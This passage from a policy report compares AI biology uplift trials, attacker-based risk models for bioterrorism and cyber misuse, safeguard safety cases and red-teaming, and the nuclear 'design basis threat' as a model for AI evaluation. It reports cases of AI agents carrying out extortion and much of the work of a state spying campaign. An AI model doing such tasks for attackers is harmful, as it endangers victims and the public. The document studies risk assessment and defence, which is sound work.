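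The second trial, by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models.

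Models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The trial's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On one of the eight sets, however, novices with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent. Both groups had received a key research paper for that set, which may have removed much of the models' advantage, and a mistake in the instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

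| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of whom could program |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Resources | Equipped laboratory, materials and internet | Computer and internet |
| Safeguards on the models | No safety classifiers | Ordinary safeguards |
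| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 (ratio of success rates) | 2.63 to 6.87 (ratio of odds) |

### How both results can hold

The simplest explanation is that the trials measured different kinds of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Unlike participants in the computer trial, those in the laboratory still had to make the right answer work after they found it.

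A laboratory trial can fail to detect a large gain in knowledge if the participants can rarely carry out a correct plan. As an invented example, suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a correct plan from 5 to 17 per cent, and the novice has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a correct plan. The novice's overall chance of success then rises from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. That is still more than a threefold increase, but with 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about one success with the model and probably none without it, a difference they could not distinguish from luck.

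Hong and colleagues also think that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Experts write most biology tests for AI models in technical language, so a model's score may reflect how useful it would be to another expert. Laboratory participants who had access to the models became less convinced over time that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

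In a later analysis for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the models. They re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a decision that participants had to make on a computer before starting one of the practical tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as making this decision correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 may have been unusually able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. But the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from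 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could show more uplift for the same kind of novice.

Skill with AI is also part of the attacker's description. In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. On the one laboratory task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. An attacker with the same knowledge of biology but more experience with AI might gain more from the models than either group of novices did.

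Neither trial reproduced an attacker's whole situation. The laboratory participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. In the trial that used written questions, Zhang and colleagues paid most participants by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, whereas a real attacker might be much more motivated. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

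### Who gains the most?

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues against concentrating on novices. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he divided attackers into novices, highly capable individuals, and groups that were somewhat, moderately or highly capable. He expects the most uplift in the middle, among people such as PhD-level scientists, because novices may fail even with AI and the most capable groups can already do terrible things without it. One example of this middle group is the expert at a US biodefence laboratory whom investigators suspected of the 2001 letter attacks.

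The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictured this as an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. A standard formula for such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

where *s* is the attacker's skill and *d* is the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model adds one unit of skill for everyone:

| Attacker | *s* − *d* without the model | Success without | Success with | Gain | Ratio |
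| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 2.6 |
| Middle | −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 1.6 |
| Expert | 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.03 |

The attacker in the middle gains far more in percentage points, but the novice has the largest proportional increase. Two evaluators who agree on every number in this table could therefore disagree about who gained the most, depending on which measure they use.

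Which attacker gains most from AI also depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that for the hardest projects, only a state programme might be close enough to success for AI to make a difference, and Moulange added top academic laboratories. For the simplest attacks, novices might benefit most because everyone else could already carry them out without AI.

The example assumes that a model helps everyone equally. Moulange doubts this, pointing out that AI coding tools help software engineers more than people who have never programmed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If trained people get more out of a model, the largest gains would shift to people with more expertise.

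Moulange's main evidence comes from Anthropic's own trials with PhD-level participants. Moulange reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no clear advantage in early 2025, Claude Opus 4 helped quite a bit, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought them close to the company's danger threshold at the end of that year. The trend is worrying, but the samples were small, partly because few suitable people can be recruited. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience of biology changed the effect of the models, but they could check this on only one task. All their participants had little experience, so the result is almost no evidence about scientists with PhDs. There is less public evidence about groups than about individuals.

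### The case for studying novices

Developers organised many of their thresholds around novices because they expected novices, who had the most room to improve, to gain first. Moulange accepts that agreeing on any common measure was useful, but suspects that convenience was also a reason, since undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. Easy recruitment does have some scientific value, because a trial needs enough people to separate a real effect from chance, and even 153 novices turned out to be too few.

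A test's result is also easier to believe when the assumed attacker is weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs at getting dangerous help from a model, but may not match a state's resources and expertise. Information about a state's capabilities is often classified, so evaluators may not know what they would have to match.

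The strongest argument for studying less skilled attackers is that there are so many of them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how a test result would change the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic. Righetti chose such attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. The calculation has this structure:

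expected deaths per year = (people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try, added up over all groups) × P(an attack causes an epidemic) × deaths in an epidemic

The groups differ in training. In the main scenario, AI can coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack, and developers add no further safeguards. The last column below is calculated from Righetti's rounded estimates and does not account for people who would be caught or stopped.

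| Group | People | Able today | Able with AI | Newly able people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 30,000 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 1.8 million |

The PhD biologists gain the most in percentage points, in line with Moulange's argument, but they are less than 1 per cent of the newly able people. Righetti assumes that an able PhD biologist is five times as likely to attempt an attack as an able science graduate in this scenario, but there are 67 times as many newly able graduates. So even if Moulange is right about which individuals gain most, most of the added risk from small-scale attackers can still come from people with less training.

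Righetti estimates that AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave slightly lower median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. Attempts are so rare that all these figures rely heavily on judgement, especially about how many people would try.

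The estimate also leaves out larger groups and state programmes, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk. This matters for the dispute with Moulange because a few capable groups could add much risk without greatly changing the number of able individuals.

Righetti's scenario assumes a ten-point rise among science graduates. The laboratory trial, on which Righetti was also a senior author, did not rule out a rise of that size. At the top of its confidence interval, the success rate with models would be about 17 per cent, or 2.62 times the control group's 6.6 per cent. The trial's participants, however, did simplified tasks in a laboratory that someone else had prepared.

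### Attackers in cyber risk models

Cybersecurity researchers have also tried to use test scores to estimate harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's ability is only one part of the risk. Evaluators must also ask whether attackers would adopt the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it and what they want. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money. AI could write convincing emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, perhaps because writing the emails was never what limited the criminals.

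Those figures are old, and attackers have since found more ambitious uses for AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. AI helped both low-skilled and state-sponsored attackers, so an evaluator who studied only one kind would have missed how it helped the other.

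*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine risk models, each of which assumes a particular type of attacker and victim. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world with little or no use of AI. For one risk model, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the quantities would change if AI reached particular scores on two tests. For the other eight, the researchers used AI models to simulate the experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

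With the best AI available at the time, risk rose in seven of the nine models. The researchers found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker or stronger attackers more. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase. An uplift trial mainly measures the chance of success. It cannot measure how many more people would attempt an attack because AI had made attacks cheaper or easier. The human experts also disagreed much more about the other three quantities than about the chance of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

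Jackson and colleagues want developers to connect their cyber thresholds to this kind of model. They found that companies typically don't base their thresholds on specific descriptions of attackers and attacks. They propose Bayesian networks, which link variables such as an attacker's skill, an AI model's ability and a victim's defences, and give each a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. New evidence about one variable then changes the estimate for the whole attack. For example, if police found that criminals were adopting AI faster than expected, evaluators could update their risk estimate even though the AI model's test scores hadn't changed. The network still needs an initial estimate for each variable, which experts often have to supply.

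### How long would a novice keep trying?

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators have applied similar reasoning to safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant below a chosen limit. The aim, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about releasing a model.

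The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Clymer and colleagues call this person a "lone wolf", but Righetti uses the term for a group of up to five people, who may have PhDs and a budget of up to $1 million. Anyone comparing the two estimates would need to account for this difference.

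The developer first estimates how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how long novices would be willing to keep trying. Together these estimates give the risk without the assistant. The developer then repeats the calculation for an assistant with no safeguards, using the results of capability tests. Next, a red team measures how much time the safeguards add for someone seeking harmful help, and the developer reduces the risk accordingly. The uplift is the remaining risk minus the risk without the assistant.

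An uplift result can depend as much on the estimate of attackers' patience as on the test itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices make an attempt, of whom 80 would give up after one month and 20 after six. Without the assistant, nobody succeeds in one month and 1 per cent succeed in six, which gives 0.2 expected successes. With the assistant, the safeguards take up a month of each person's time, so the impatient novices all fail. The patient ones have five useful months, and 8 per cent of them succeed, which gives 1.6 expected successes and an uplift of 1.4. If 40 of the novices were patient instead of 20, the uplift would double to 2.8 with no change in the assistant, the safeguards or the red team's results.

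The red team has to be a good substitute for the attacker too. The safety case includes a claim that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have comparable resources and have good reasons to try hard. A developer could make this claim plausible for a novice with $30,000 by hiring skilled people and paying them for success, but a similar claim would be much harder to support if the attacker were a state.

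Clymer and colleagues also claim that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one specified route. Their method does not test this claim, so the developer needs separate evidence for it. If Moulange is right about trained scientists, this claim may be the hardest part of the case to defend. A developer could show that its safeguards lead almost every novice to give up and still know little about how they would affect a scientist who needs help with only one difficult step.

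## Could a nuclear-style threat specification work for AI misuse?

Web and preprint searches found no proposal that applies a DBT, by that name, to tests of AI misuse. One may exist in internal or classified work, or in a publication the searches missed. Several authors have proposed parts of the idea, and others have proposed nuclear-style regulation for a different problem, the theft of model weights.

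### The nearest proposals

Zhang's taxonomy comes closest to a DBT, because a developer would use it to specify the attacker in writing before testing a model. Zhang contrasts it with frameworks that cybersecurity teams already use. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' tactics from real incidents, and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven stages. Both describe what attackers have done, so they are less useful for thinking about people who have not yet acted. However, the taxonomy only provides terms for describing attackers, while a DBT also settles which attacker a company must be ready for. Zhang leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to future work.

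Other proposals cover smaller parts of the idea. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers, governments and civil society groups to agree on the most plausible AI-enabled threats to nuclear sites, and to design tests that do not need classified information. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests should measure how a model changes a credible route to harm, as well as whether it can do a given task. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) expected shared catalogues of attackers' methods to help developers find gaps in their defences, but said this approach to misuse was still being developed.

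Proposals for protecting weights and data centres need separate treatment. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that US agencies speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres and that the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its industry partnerships to AI developers. A data centre resembles a nuclear plant because one owner controls what the attacker wants at a known site, whereas someone misusing a model may be a paying customer who never goes near the building.

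### Lessons from seven security regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), takes the comparison with nuclear regulation further, although it too is mainly about the security of AI companies. It compares seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

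They found no single best answer to who should set the requirements. The government usually set them where a failure could endanger the public, as at nuclear and chemical sites. Payment card companies wrote and enforced their own standards, because one careless member could weaken the whole system. In the electricity industry, a trade body wrote voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies that did not comply.

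The evidence on who should check compliance was clearer. The US health department at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess themselves, and found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing them. In 2019 auditors found that defence contractors who had vouched for their own cybersecurity lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. The Department of Defense now requires many contractors to be independently assessed. Mitch and colleagues concluded that self-assessment alone is not enough, which is relevant to AI developers who decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the researchers could not tell which regimes produced the best security, because little data on security performance is public.

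They then sketched four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who sets the requirements | Who checks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory government standards ("SAFE-AI") | A new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce | The institute's inspectors and government penetration testers |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of the federal programme that approves cloud services | Accredited outside assessors |
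| Industry certification | A consortium of AI developers | Outside auditors and a consortium committee |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with voluntary technical standards | Mostly the company, with optional government tests |

The first approach, SAFE-AI, most resembles nuclear regulation. Congress would create it by law. The institute would sort developers into tiers by the computation used to train their models, and those above 10²⁶ operations would have to prepare for attacks by states. Each of these developers would write a security plan for its site, and the institute would review the plan and inspect the site. Specialists from the NSA or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could then carry out mock attacks.

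Mitch and colleagues do not discuss DBTs, even though nuclear regulation is one of their cases, and SAFE-AI has no equivalent. Their example of a requirement is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from gaining access to, removing or tampering with model weights. This specifies the kind of attacker and what the attacker wants, but not how many attackers there are, what inside help they have or how long they can spend.

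Elsewhere, Mitch and colleagues use RAND's security levels to fill this gap. They expect SAFE-AI to have the strictest security requirements of the four approaches. Yet its requirements for protection against states would generally aim for RAND's third and fourth levels, while the top tier of the voluntary federal programme would require the fifth, which RAND designed to defend against top-priority state operations. A written description of the attacker might have exposed this inconsistency.

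SAFE-AI is meant to prevent misuse as well as theft, but its detailed requirements concern the security of the developer's systems, not what customers can do with the developer's models.

### The case for a shared attacker

The main practical argument for a common specification is that it would make results comparable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) observes that every current threshold depends on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean. If two developers tested the same attacker on the same task, a ten-point gain would mean the same thing in both reports, though they would still have to judge whether it was significant. Zhang cites RAND research on biology tests which found that even small differences in participants' expertise and resources can have large, unexpected effects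 on the results.

Fixing the attacker before a test would also prevent a developer from choosing one afterwards. Zhang points out that medicine and economics have suffered from reporting bias where researchers did not commit to their methods in advance. Suppose that an AI model gives real uplift to five kinds of attacker, and that a separate trial for each kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the trials are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67) that at least one misses the uplift, and a developer that could choose which trial to publish could then report only that reassuring result.

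A written description of the attacker would make it easier to see where people disagree. As Shah and colleagues describe the process, a developer considers which attackers might misuse a model, defines the level of ability at which misuse could occur, and maps that level to a score on its tests. A critic who sees only the score cannot tell whether to object to the choice of attacker, the threshold or the test. In nuclear regulation, the NRC's staff had already described a stronger attacker in writing, so GAO could show that the commissioners had removed two weapons from the 2003 DBT.

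The argument about responsibility is partly economic. Mitch and colleagues explain that companies in a competitive industry may spend too little on security if they think their rivals are doing the same, and that common requirements can reduce this problem. A DBT also marks roughly where the company's duty ends and the government's begins. AI developers have no such official line, so it seems each developer now has to draw its own.

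None of these arguments requires AI to resemble nuclear power closely. They would also support a common specification based on another model, such as the trial plans that Zhang prefers.

### Can the analogy survive the differences?

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, depends heavily on private companies, and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the nuclear precedent still gives researchers concepts for describing a problem, examples of failed policies to avoid, and a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

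The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. Some works in the review treat its failure as a warning that rivals will reject a plan that seems to lock in one country's lead. Others use the plan to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Hatz included only works that made recommendations based on the nuclear precedent, so the review probably leaves out works that simply rejected the comparison. It is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence of how often the analogy leads them to good policy.

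Hatz's argument supports using the DBT as a source of questions. Whether the DBT could also be a model for AI rules depends on how nuclear security and AI misuse differ.

**An AI model can add to an attacker's capabilities.** A DBT, by contrast, holds those capabilities constant while inspectors test the defence. CSIS describes the route to harm as a ladder. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI can supply others, and the attacker still has to find the rest.

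In nuclear security, assuming a stronger attacker is the cautious choice, but in an uplift test it may not be. Suppose a specification assumed the attacker was an expert in chemistry, and the model mainly helped by explaining chemistry to people who did not understand it. A test might find no uplift because the assumed attacker already had that knowledge. In a test of safeguards, assuming a more skilled attacker would be cautious again. None of these authors draws this contrast, but it suggests that one specification could not simply serve both kinds of test.

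A nuclear licensee controls the site that an attacker has to enter. The harm from AI misuse happens outside the developer's site, so the developer controls only the part of an attack that involves its model. Laboratories, suppliers, police and potential victims control the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of making a good plan, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the plan. The overall chance of success is 0.2 per cent. If a model raises the chance of making a good plan to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 1 per cent. Better checks by suppliers that cut the chance of getting the materials to 4 per cent would bring the overall chance back to 0.2 per cent, with no change to the model.

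Requiring the developer to "defeat" this attacker would make the developer responsible for things it could not control. Lackner and Kara (2025) reach a similar conclusion about attacks on nuclear sites in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They think it unrealistic to expect AI safeguards to block every way of using a model to help attack a nuclear facility, because facilities vary so much and keep so much secret. They want developers and nuclear security bodies to share responsibility, with the nuclear side taking most of it. Their paper grew out of workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, funded and held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, although they describe their research as independent.

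The economic argument for outside requirements is stronger than the one based on comparing sites. Mitch and colleagues argue that in AI, as in the nuclear and chemical industries, the public would suffer most of the losses from a catastrophe, so companies have too little reason to prevent one. This argument holds wherever the harm happens. It supports giving developers some duty set by others, but not giving them the same duty as a reactor operator.

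**Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them.** When the NRC strengthened the DBTs in 2003, it could order existing plants to improve their defences. A developer that hosts its own model can respond similarly to a stronger attacker, by updating filters or withdrawing access. A developer that has released the weights can apply a new specification only to future models.

The issue is pressing because open-weight models trail the best closed models by just six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Zhang cites. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting open-weight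 releases is one of the strongest available safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose such restrictions.

Zhang therefore thinks it most urgent to specify the attacker for these models. The IAEA allows a margin in the DBT for a new facility because adding defences later is expensive. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add them later, so the case for a margin when specifying the attacker seems even stronger. However, a national specification would not cover developers in other countries, whose models people could download just as easily.

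**Governments hold much of the threat information.** This is the difference that most favours a government role. An AI developer writing its own DBT would lack the intelligence that the NRC uses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that public information is a limited guide to what a state could do.

Mitch and colleagues describe several ways to share the information. The government could give security clearances to some AI company employees, or issue declassified summaries that leave out the sources. It could also run its own tests. Some government red teams use classified intelligence to imitate particular states, and CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. But government red teams are short of staff, CISA cut its own in early 2025, and companies may not want officials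 inside their networks.

More information from the government would not necessarily help, either. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail about current attacks, which companies can often get themselves, and too little about attackers' broader capabilities and aims. A DBT does describe those capabilities and aims. But the proposals mostly concern attacks on AI companies, and intelligence about hackers who steal weights would not help a developer work out who might misuse a model to make a weapon.

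Developers also have information that governments need, since they know what their models can do and see some attempts at misuse. In the nuclear system, the state describes the attacker and the company describes the site. An AI developer would also have to help describe how the attacker might change.

**AI changes faster than nuclear rules.** The NRC has revised the public text of its DBTs only twice since 1979, and Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that cyber capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace. Lackner and Kara argue that a "static, checklist approach" cannot keep nuclear facilities secure against people who use AI.

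Even repeating the threat assessment every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA suggests, might be too slow. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, abilities found only in the best closed models at one review would probably be available in open-weight models by the next.

The nuclear comparison is less discouraging for specifying the attacker than for specifying the model. A graduate's training, a budget of $50,000 or a deadline of three months means much the same from one year to the next. An attacker's skill with AI and the publicly available tools change much faster. A specification might therefore stay useful for some attributes while going out of date on others. The NRC already separates a stable public rule from guidance that it can revise more quickly, although it keeps that guidance secret.

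Faster rule-making has its own risks. The US standards agency, NIST, is trying to speed up its AI work by publishing very early drafts. Mitch and colleagues warn that this could lock in methods before anyone knows which work best.

### The danger of borrowing the name

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping a trusted safety term while changing the method behind it. They write mainly about military AI, but their criticism applies to any attempt to borrow the term "design basis threat".

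One of Khlaaf and West's examples is the safety case, which engineers traditionally use to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. They complain that Google DeepMind's policy uses one to help set the target, which confuses deciding how much risk is acceptable with showing that a system stays below that level. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, rather than searching a model for harmful answers.

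Khlaaf and West's larger concern is who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which was comparable to the risks people accept in daily life. But he held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West think AI companies have taken over that decision.

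The same objection would apply to a company that called its own description of an attacker a "DBT". In US nuclear regulation, the term implies an attacker chosen by a regulator, a legal duty and outside inspection. A company's voluntary document might be useful without any of these, but calling it a DBT would suggest more assurance than the company had provided.

This is a better argument against the name than against specifying attackers. Khlaaf and West also criticise AI tests for measuring general abilities without considering a particular use or setting. A description of the attacker would supply part of that context, but it would not address their objection to companies setting their own limits.

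Khlaaf and West also dispute the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that AI is a tool for supporting or automating decisions and not itself a weapon. This objection matters less for a DBT, which describes attackers and can apply to a power station as well as a bomb.

Their account of nuclear regulation is rather generous, however. They say elected representatives, regulators and experts largely set US safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. The DBT is a poor example of this, since the NRC's commissioners decided in 2003 which weapons to assume attackers would have, without agreed criteria or a public explanation. If a regulator specified the attacker for AI misuse evaluations, companies would no longer set their own test, but the public might still be unable to find out why the regulator chose that attacker.
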